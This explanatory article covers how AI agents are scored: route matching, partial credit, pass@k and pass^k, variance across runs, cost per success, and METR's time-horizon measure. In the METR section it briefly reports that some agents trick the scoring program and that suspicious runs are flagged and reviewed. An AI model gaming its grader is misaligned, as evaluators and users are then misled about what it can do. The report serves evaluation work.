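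Professional work often produces a document or design that has no single correct form. Agents' Last Exam has more than 1,000 tasks of this kind, from experts in 55 fields. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) explains that the agent uses real software on a Windows or Linux machine, and that programs and LLM judges then compare its output files with hidden reference files. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 on this benchmark, at 5% of the cost. Fable's score excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

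### Comparing the agent's route with a reference

A grader can also compare the agent's tool calls with a reference sequence. Lassiter and Bent give the usual formulas, in which precision P is the share of the agent's calls that match the reference and recall R is the share of the reference calls that the agent made. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R). A strict version requires the right tool and arguments, such as the correct order number, while a looser one compares only the tools' names. ICLR Blogposts lists related metrics, including an F1 score for the order of the tools and the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other.

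Suppose the reference for the refund is to find the account by email, fetch the order, and refund the original card. One agent finds the account by name and zip code, which the shop's rules allow, then reads the customer's profile, fetches the order, and refunds the right card. Two of its four calls match the reference, so its precision is 2/4, its recall is 2/3, and its F1 is 0.57. Another agent makes the same three calls as the reference but refunds the wrong card.

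| Measure | Different route, right card | Reference route, wrong card |
|---|---|---|
| End state | 1 | 0 |
| F1, tool names only | 0.57 | 1 |
| F1, names and arguments | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| F1, pairs of consecutive tools | 0.40 | 1 |
| Success weighted by path length | 0.75 | 0 |

All three F1 scores are higher for the agent that failed. The last row adapts a measure from robot navigation that Lassiter and Bent also describe: S × ℓ/max(p, ℓ), where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, ℓ is the shortest possible length and p is the actual length. This measure compares routes only by length, so the successful agent loses a quarter of its score for the extra call but nothing for finding the account another way.

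Redundant calls lower precision but leave recall unchanged. An agent that reads six wrong orders before finding the right one makes nine calls when three would have been enough, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.33. Precision alone does not show whether the agent was repeating itself or had no better way to find the order.

*Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) graded plans for answering business questions from call-centre data. Each plan received a score out of 100 on seven criteria, including whether each step could be carried out and whether the plan repeated work. It also received an F1 score against a reference plan that people had verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest total, 84.8, but only 30% of its plans had an F1 above 85%, compared with 46% of GPT-4o's plans with the same kind of prompt. An LLM judge did all the grading from the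 text of the plans, so neither result shows which plans would have produced correct answers.

Benchmarks still use matching partly because it is convenient. Yehudai and colleagues contrast WebArena, whose working websites allow tests of the outcome, with Mind2Web, an offline benchmark that compares each predicted action with a recorded one. Without a live website, there is no final result to inspect. When a working environment is available, grading the end state is usually fairer, with separate checks for the few required steps, such as getting the customer's agreement.

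### Credit for part of the task

All these methods can give a failed attempt a zero, however far it got. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced the *progress rate* to measure the difference. They divide a task into K subgoals and define f(s, gₖ) as 1 if state s shows that subgoal gₖ has been reached and 0 if not. The progress rate after t steps is

rₜ = max over 0 ≤ i ≤ t of (1/K) Σ f(sᵢ, gₖ), with the sum over k = 1, …, K.

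The progress rate is the largest share of subgoals achieved in any state so far, so an agent keeps its credit even if it later undoes its work. For the goal of putting a clean egg in the microwave, the subgoals are to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. Where software can compare a state directly with the goal, as with a spreadsheet, f measures how similar they are instead of the share of subgoals achieved.

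Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, simulate a small software firm and give points for checkpoints in each task. Their partial score is

S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × S_full,

where S_full is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Half the credit therefore depends on finishing.

Suppose a refund has five subgoals: find the account, fetch the order, list the details, get confirmation and issue the refund. An agent completes the first three and then hands the customer to a human. Its progress rate is 3/5 = 0.6. With one point per checkpoint, its score under Xu and colleagues' formula is 0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. However, they weight checkpoints by importance. If issuing the refund were worth three points and the other checkpoints one each, the score would be 0.5 × 3/7, or about 0.21. The success rate counts the attempt as 0, but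 *AgencyBench* (2026) passes any task that scores at least 60%, so this attempt would pass under a rubric with five equal items.

Kerboua and colleagues score the share of criteria passed, but count a criterion as failed if one it depends on has failed. If the agent issues the refund without asking for confirmation, a simple count gives it 4/5, but it gets 3/5 if the refund criterion depends on the confirmation criterion.

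Someone still has to write a check for each subgoal. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reduces that work by describing the subgoals in short, plain-language notes and having an LLM judge decide which ones the agent reached.

### The case for and against partial credit

Partial credit is most useful when few attempts succeed. OSWorld 2.0 added partial scores because pass-or-fail grading proved too coarse for its long tasks. Since every success earns full credit, readers can also use the published averages to estimate how far the failed attempts got.

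| Benchmark and model | Tasks completed | Average partial score | Average share of credit earned in failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Pro, GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 75.0% | 34% |
| WebArena-Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 73.5% | 30% |
| WebArena-Pro, Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 73.8% | 33% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| TheAgentCompany, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 39.3% | 26% |

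For example, the last column for OSWorld 2.0 is (54.8 − 20.6)/(100 − 20.6), or 43%. The calculation for TheAgentCompany also has to undo the halving in the benchmark's partial-score formula. Without that halving, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average partial score would have been about 48% instead of 39.3%, so partial scores from different benchmarks are comparable only if the formulas are the same.

Partial scores can help show why an agent failed, especially alongside the trajectory. On WebArena-Pro, five coding agents earned some credit in 59% of their failed attempts. In one, Kimi 3.1 Pro collected the order and contact details from two applications and prepared a sales order in a third, but used up its 50 steps before saving it. A developer might respond by raising the step limit or making the harness more efficient, but neither would help an agent that could not find the details. On *OSWorld 2.0*,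 agents usually handled individual actions well but forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, and failed to verify their work. They spent less than 7% of their steps and tokens finding and repairing their own mistakes.

The objection to partial credit is that an unsaved sales order is worth nothing to the company. The early subgoals of a task are often look-ups, which change nothing. In the refund example, the agent scored 0.6 and the customer still had no refund. Because none of the formulas above subtracts anything for damage, an agent that completes the first four steps and then refunds the wrong card would score 0.8, although the shop would have been better off if the agent had done nothing.

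Subgoals, like reference routes, can penalize an agent for reaching the goal in a different way. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of their problems so that each goal had only one sequence of subgoals. Real tasks may allow several. For example, an agent that finds a clean egg on the counter has no reason to complete a subgoal of opening the fridge. OSWorld 2.0 avoids much of this problem by checking conditions in the final state, in any order, but a condition can still be too loose. It gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a grader that checks only the places along the way would also give credit for a driving route.

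The choice of score made little difference when comparing the top models on WebArena-Pro. Claude Opus 5.5's completion rate was 1.6 percentage points higher than Kimi 3.1 Pro's, and its partial score was 0.3 points lower. With 300 tasks, either gap could easily be due to chance.

Whether a score counts only completed tasks or also gives partial credit makes a large difference to what it means for a user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. If that is the share of tasks completed, the model finishes nearly three quarters of them. If it includes partial credit, and failed attempts earn 43% of the credit on average, the model finishes only about half.

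## Does it succeed every time, and at what cost?

Two metrics based on repeated attempts show whether an agent is erratic or predictable, which an average success rate doesn't show. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed.

pass@k comes from code generation, where tests can pick out the one program that works, so extra attempts are useful. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because customer service needs consistency. A customer whose refund went to the wrong card gains nothing if another attempt would have worked.

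If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A benchmark averages these over its tasks. Suppose the average success rate is 80%. If the agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, pass^8 is 0.8^8, or about 17%, and pass@8 is almost 100%. If it always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the rest, pass^8 and pass@8 are both 80%. An average of 80% is therefore consistent with a pass^8 anywhere from 17% to 80%.

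Evaluators don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a (zero if b is larger than a), the unbiased estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k).

The pass^k estimate is the share of possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 simulated banking tasks, eight times each. In one task, the models tended to deduct processing fees from a customer's credit and then charge the same fees again, which usually left the customer $344.20 short. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks on this task in two of its eight attempts. Eight attempts form 28 pairs. Both attempts succeeded in one pair, so pass^2 is 1/28, or 3.6%. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 pairs, so pass@2 is 13/28, or 46%.

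Replacing p with c/n overestimates pass^2 on average. Here it gives (2/8)², or 6.3%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut in effect draws runs with replacement, so it can count the same successful run twice.

### What repeated runs show

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, runs each agent six times per task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person around two hours. But on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every run, all six results would have been the same on only about 3% of these tasks.

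Models other than GPT-5 show the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. They would have expected about 60% if runs were independent and a model's chance of success depended only on task length. The difference is probably because tasks of equal length are not equally hard for a given model.

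On business tasks, some agents are far more erratic. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 tasks in areas such as retail, hotel booking and insurance, with 20 attempts at each. Programs checked the final state of the databases, and on some tasks an LLM judge also checked the agent's last message. Here are the results for five of the models.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved every time | Tasks solved sometimes | Tasks never solved |
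|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra's average is seven points below GPT-5.4's, but it succeeded on every attempt at nearly twice as many tasks. It also failed every attempt at more tasks. Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 tasks at least once, so it could gain the most from retries, but only if someone can tell which attempt worked. This is hard to judge from the outside, because in about two thirds of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues examined, the agent had changed a record and finished with no error in the last tool response. A failed attempt may also issue a wrong refund that a retry doesn't undo.

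The counts in the table are more trustworthy than the pass^20 figures that Li and colleagues report, which use the shortcut. The shortcut gives GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 31%, although the model solved only 25% of the tasks on every attempt. Even 20 successes in a row don't prove that an agent will always succeed, because an agent with an 86% chance of success per attempt has such a streak about one time in 20. The counts may also understate a model's reliability, because Li and colleagues counted technical errors as failures, and some of those may not be the model's fault.

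Bank-World shows a similar split. On tasks without further instructions from the user, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 38.5% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 42.0%. Their pass^8 scores were 0% and 24%. There were only 25 such tasks, so 24% is six tasks.

Comparing the metrics can also show what training has changed. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the average success of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, from 52% to 61%. Milletarì and Kundu found that the model's pass@20 barely changed. The training seems to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, without enabling it to solve new ones.

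### Rewording, faults and confidence

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one kind of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues also measured robustness, predictability and safety for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks that require browsing the web and handling files.

To measure robustness to rewording, the researchers gave each task in five paraphrases and divided the success rate on these by the success rate on the original wording, capping the result at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. They also made tools fail at random 20% of the time and changed details such as date formats. Most models coped well with the failures and format changes, but many still did worse when the request was rephrased, even though an agent should treat "cancel my subscription" and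 "end my plan" the same way.

To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after each task how confident it was that it had succeeded. An agent is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its success rate, for example if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. But an agent that reports 80% on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help its owner choose which results to check. That takes *discrimination*, which means reporting higher confidence on successes than on failures. The Brier score combines both, as 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent that always reports 80% scores 0.84, and one that reports 100% on every success and 0% on every failure scores 1. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has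 generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that success improved greatly over two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Their overall score partly reflects choices that a user might not share. For example, it penalizes an agent for taking different routes to the same result, which matters to an auditor but perhaps not to a customer. The airline part uses only 26 tasks, because they dropped those with known errors. Newer models may also be more consistent. GPT-5.2 had mixed results on 386 of Li and colleagues' 507 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on only 129, though Kimi-K3 is an exception to this trend.

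*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on an outside environment or keep a memory.

### How many runs and how many tasks?

A single run can be very misleading. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. Averaging over many tasks removes much of this variation, but not all. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

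Part of the variation comes from choosing each next token at random. Setting the "temperature" to 0 should remove this randomness, but the scores varied about as much as before, because small rounding and scheduling differences in the computers still change the output. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. One run looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

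Let σ be the standard deviation of an agent's single-run score and δ the true difference between two agents. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues observed a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. At that level, detecting a 5-point difference between two agents takes 2 runs of each, a 2-point difference takes 9, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points and come from one run.

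However, these runs only settle which agent is better on those 500 tasks. Usually people want to know which is better on tasks of that kind, and then the choice of tasks adds uncertainty of its own. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average score over M tasks with N runs each as

(τ² + q/N)/M,

where τ² is the variance of the success probability between tasks and q is the average of p(1 − p). More runs shrink only the q term.

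The erratic agent with a 70% chance on each of 50 tasks has a τ² of 0, so 20 runs could cut its standard error from 6.5 points to about 1.5. For the predictable agent that always solves the same 35 tasks, τ² is 0.21 and q is 0. Its standard error stays at 6.5 points after any number of runs, because repeating the same tasks gives no information about other tasks. Treating repeated runs as new tasks hides this remaining uncertainty. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, this gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure was 7.3.

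Li and colleagues' test doesn't show which of its top two models is better on average, even after 10,140 attempts by each. Claude Opus 5 scored 66.50% with a standard error of 1.91 points, and GPT-5.4 scored 65.36% with a standard error of 1.63. If the two errors are independent, the 1.14-point difference has a standard error of √(1.91² + 1.63²) = 2.51. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.14 ± 1.96 × 2.51, or from −3.8 to +6.1 points, which includes zero.

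A gap of 5 points would have been just large enough to distinguish from noise. Detecting a gap of 1.14 points would require around 9,500 tasks instead of the benchmark's 507. More runs would barely help, since run-to-run variation accounts for less than 5% of the variance in either score. Comparing the models task by task would probably narrow the interval, because tasks hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

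### What a success costs

Evaluators measure the tokens, money, time or steps a model uses. These figures mean little without the success rate. MiniMax-M2.5 made the fewest tool calls of the 18 models, 5.6 per attempt, and its whole test cost $59, but it succeeded in 19 of 10,140 attempts. *Cost per success* is the total cost, including failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. Li and colleagues calculated it from the tokens each model used and the prices listed on September 20, 2026. They also divided the total cost by the number of tasks the model solved in every one of its 20 attempts.

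| Model | Total cost | Cost per success | Total cost per task solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $800 | $0.127 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | $870 | $0.131 | $6.80 |
| Kimi-K3 | $1,406 | $0.242 | $20.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,721 | $0.291 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $3,206 | $0.475 | $13.30 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $59 | $3.130 | none solved |
| o3-pro | $36,803 | $18.796 | $9,200.75 |

Counting cost changes the ranking a good deal. Claude Opus 5 has the highest average success but ranks twelfth of 18 on cost per success. GPT-6 Astra ranks eighth on cost per success and second on cost per task solved every time. The figures in the last column grow with the number of attempts in the test, so they are not the price of a dependable result and are comparable only between models that had the same number of attempts.

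Evaluators often draw a *cost frontier* instead of a single ranking. It includes only the agents that no other agent beats on both cost and performance. When performance means average success, the frontier consists of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra replaces GPT-5.6 Sol if performance instead means solving a task every time.

The same comparison can reveal wasteful ways of using a model. In their planning tests, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that the more elaborate prompting methods used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as simply asking for a plan, with no clear gain. Tree of Thoughts, in which the model generates and compares several partial plans, was not on the frontier because methods that used fewer tokens did at least as well.

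Cost per success includes the cost of running failed attempts but not the cost of correcting their mistakes, such as a wrong refund. Claude Opus 5 cost about 23 cents more per attempt than GPT-5.4 and failed 1.14 percentage points less often. If that difference is taken at face value, the extra spending pays off once an average failure costs more than about $20 to correct. If the true difference were 6.1 points, the top of the confidence interval, the threshold would be about $4. At the bottom of the interval, Claude Opus 5 fails more often than GPT-5.4, so the extra spending would not pay off at any failure cost.

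## How long a task can it finish?

A success rate means little to someone who doesn't know the tasks, and rates from different benchmarks can't be compared. METR's *time horizon* measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, a scale most people understand. A 50% time horizon of two hours means METR expects the agent to succeed on half of the tasks that take such a person two hours. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in a March 2025 paper.

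### From timed people to a horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. The set it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length of the task is (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours. The ordinary average would be 2 hours and 20 minutes, because it gives more weight to the slowest person.

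Next, METR staff choose a harness using a small separate set of tasks, then give the agent several independent runs at each task in the main set, with a limit on tokens and time. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Some agents trick the scoring program, so METR flags suspicious runs by machine and by hand, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score.

The third step is to fit a curve that predicts success from task length. Alexander Barry sets out the formula in a March 2026 analysis for METR (2026). In a slightly rearranged form, it is

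p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t. The fitting procedure chooses h and β for each agent so that the observed passes and fails are as likely as possible. Some tasks come in families of similar ones, and each task in a large family counts for less. The curve is a *logistic* curve in the logarithm of t, which means that it falls in an S shape from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. β sets how steeply it falls.

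The last step is to read off the horizons. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), so h is the 50% horizon. Solving for t at any other success probability p gives

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

and for 80% this is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent has an h of 120 minutes and a β of 1. Its 50% horizon is 120 minutes, its 80% horizon is 120 × 1/4 = 30 minutes, and its chance of finishing an eight-hour task is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A second agent has the same h but a β of 2. Its 80% horizon is 120 × (1/4)^(1/2) = 60 minutes, and its chance on an eight-hour task is 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%. METR's best-known chart plots 50% horizons against release dates, so both agents would appear at the same height, even though the second is more likely to finish tasks shorter than two hours and less likely to finish longer ones.

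### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. The most common mistake is to read it as how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up.

A model's time horizon doesn't measure the share of a person's job that the model can do, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have results that a program can check. The people METR times start with no background knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would need less time. The time horizon also applies only to this kind of work. Horizons for using a computer by sight, for example, were 40 to 100 times shorter.

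Kwa, writing for METR (2026), warns that a horizon of X hours does not mean people can hand over all tasks shorter than X, since some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the degree of automation, because even if an agent needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

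A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a thousand one-hour tasks, not one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows about the earlier ones.

### From one hour to 27

When METR published the measure in March 2025, the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a task was confusing or its scoring was faulty. The new set gave noticeably different results for some models.

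| | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| 50% horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min |
| 50% horizon of GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min |
| 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

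The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the recent trend became faster because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had no strict rule for choosing tasks, so neither set is obviously the right one.

The models soon became too capable for this set as well. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The model failed too few tasks to determine the upper end of its curve precisely, so a handful of tasks could change the estimate a lot. When Barry left out the 34 tasks whose details were public, the estimate dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks,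 and Barry suspects that the model is simply very good at the optimisation problems among them. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The solution was to find harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. As a rough check, going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, which over the 20 months between the two reports is 4.2 months per doubling, although the two horizons were measured on different tasks.

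The new set also includes more open-ended work, and models are still weaker at tasks that call for judgement, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. But on coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to judge the pace from a single model. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". But in November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast.

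### Is a longer task a harder one?

The time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, offers a way to check, because it can estimate how hard a task is for AI without using human times at all. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability α and each question a difficulty θ. The chance of a correct answer is

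P = 1/(1 + e^−(α − θ)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher, and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which models solved which tasks, so a task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty.

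METR's formula has the same shape, with the logarithm of human time in place of θ, so each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. In their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and let difficulty follow any smooth curve that never falls as human time rises. They also let individual tasks and families of tasks be harder or easier than is typical for their length.

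Overall, the time a task takes a person predicted well how hard it was for an AI. But it predicted almost nothing for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, because difficulty barely rose with length in that range. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's logarithmic chart.

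The new curve also predicted results better than a version of METR's method. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly hid a fifth of the task families, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the hidden results. The new curve did better on all 12 scores they used. Most of the improvement came from models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new estimate of the horizon lay outside METR's published 95% confidence interval. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same curves.

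METR's chart may measure ability better than it measures task length. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their own statistical model and plotted them beside METR's horizons, and the two sets of points almost coincided (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). Equal steps on the chart would then represent roughly equal gains in ability, but the labels in minutes would be wrong in the flat region.

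This partly answers Gregory Lewis's objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026). Lewis argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, so they can't settle whether progress is speeding up. The Rasch model does supply distances between models, but only in the odds of success on METR's tasks. They don't show whether equal distances matter equally outside the test. The flat region was a surprise among tasks that people can do in half an hour, so there may be others among tasks that take several days. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the roughly straight relationship continues beyond the tasks they had.

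### How far off could the human times be?

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although for 29% of the 228 tasks it is an expert's estimate rather than the time of someone who succeeded. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates are within a factor of four.

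*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the new tasks have errors of that size, a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

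The trend holds up better than the individual figures because the doubling time depends only on the ratios between horizons. If the people METR timed took twice as long as typical professionals would, every t and h in the formula would be twice what it should be, but the ratios and the doubling time would stay the same.

An error that grows with task length does affect the trend. Kwa argues that even this makes little difference, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. An error that built up steadily to a factor of 2.3 over the whole range would add or remove 1.2 doublings, or 9%. But if the same error built up entirely between 1 hour and 12 hours, a range of only 3.6 doublings, it would change the trend there by a third. Most of the long tasks have no timed successes, and Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that METR could therefore be misjudging how much progress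 accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

Correcting the times could raise or lower the horizons. METR ignores people's failed attempts because they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if someone gives up after six hours, the task may well take longer than that, and ErnestScribbler found that counting such attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Correcting for random error has the opposite effect for the strongest models. The tasks listed as longest probably include many whose times are too high, just as the top scorers in an exam include some who were lucky. Barry's rough correction lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though he could not rule out a much smaller effect.

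### Constant risk and the 80% horizon

METR chose the logistic curve because it is simple and widely used, not because of a theory about why agents fail. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a different curve in 2025, based on the idea that an agent has the same risk of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, as a radioactive substance decays:

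p(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The half-life h is also the 50% horizon. To find the 80% horizon, set 0.8 = 2^(−t/h) and solve for t:

t = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 × h.

If the risk is constant, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon. With the logistic curve, the ratio depends on β. All the agents in this table have a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Task length | Logistic, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 2 | Constant risk |
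|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 98% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 94% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 80% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 20% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% | 6% |
| *80% horizon* | *30 min* | *60 min* | *39 min* |

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) tested constant risk on 50 mathematical programming problems, measuring each problem's length from the five fastest human solutions. When Holmes and Schmitt grouped problems of similar length, the curve fitted fairly well, with a median R² of 0.92 across 22 model configurations. Grouping averages away much of the variation between problems, so the fit is weaker support than an R² of 0.92 would usually be, and Holmes and Schmitt call it moderate.

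METR's own published horizons fit the constant-risk assumption poorly. Under constant risk, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, rather than the 44 minutes expected at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon.

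One possible reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Suppose an agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half the tasks of every length and 8 hours on the other half. Its average success rate falls to 80% at about 20 minutes and to 50% at about 90 minutes. The ratio of those times is 0.22, even though the risk of failure stays constant throughout any given task. Unequal difficulty would also fit the finding that repeated runs of the same task mostly end the same way.

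The logistic curve may cause some of the gap. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a strong model fails a few of them, the fitting procedure makes the whole curve shallower. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over 2 hours, which raised it to about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

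Barry also tried a curve in which the risk can rise or fall during a task, with constant risk as a special case. On held-out tasks, it predicted about as well as METR's curve. A logistic curve with the same β for every model predicted best. The choice of curve changed the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2, both within METR's confidence intervals.

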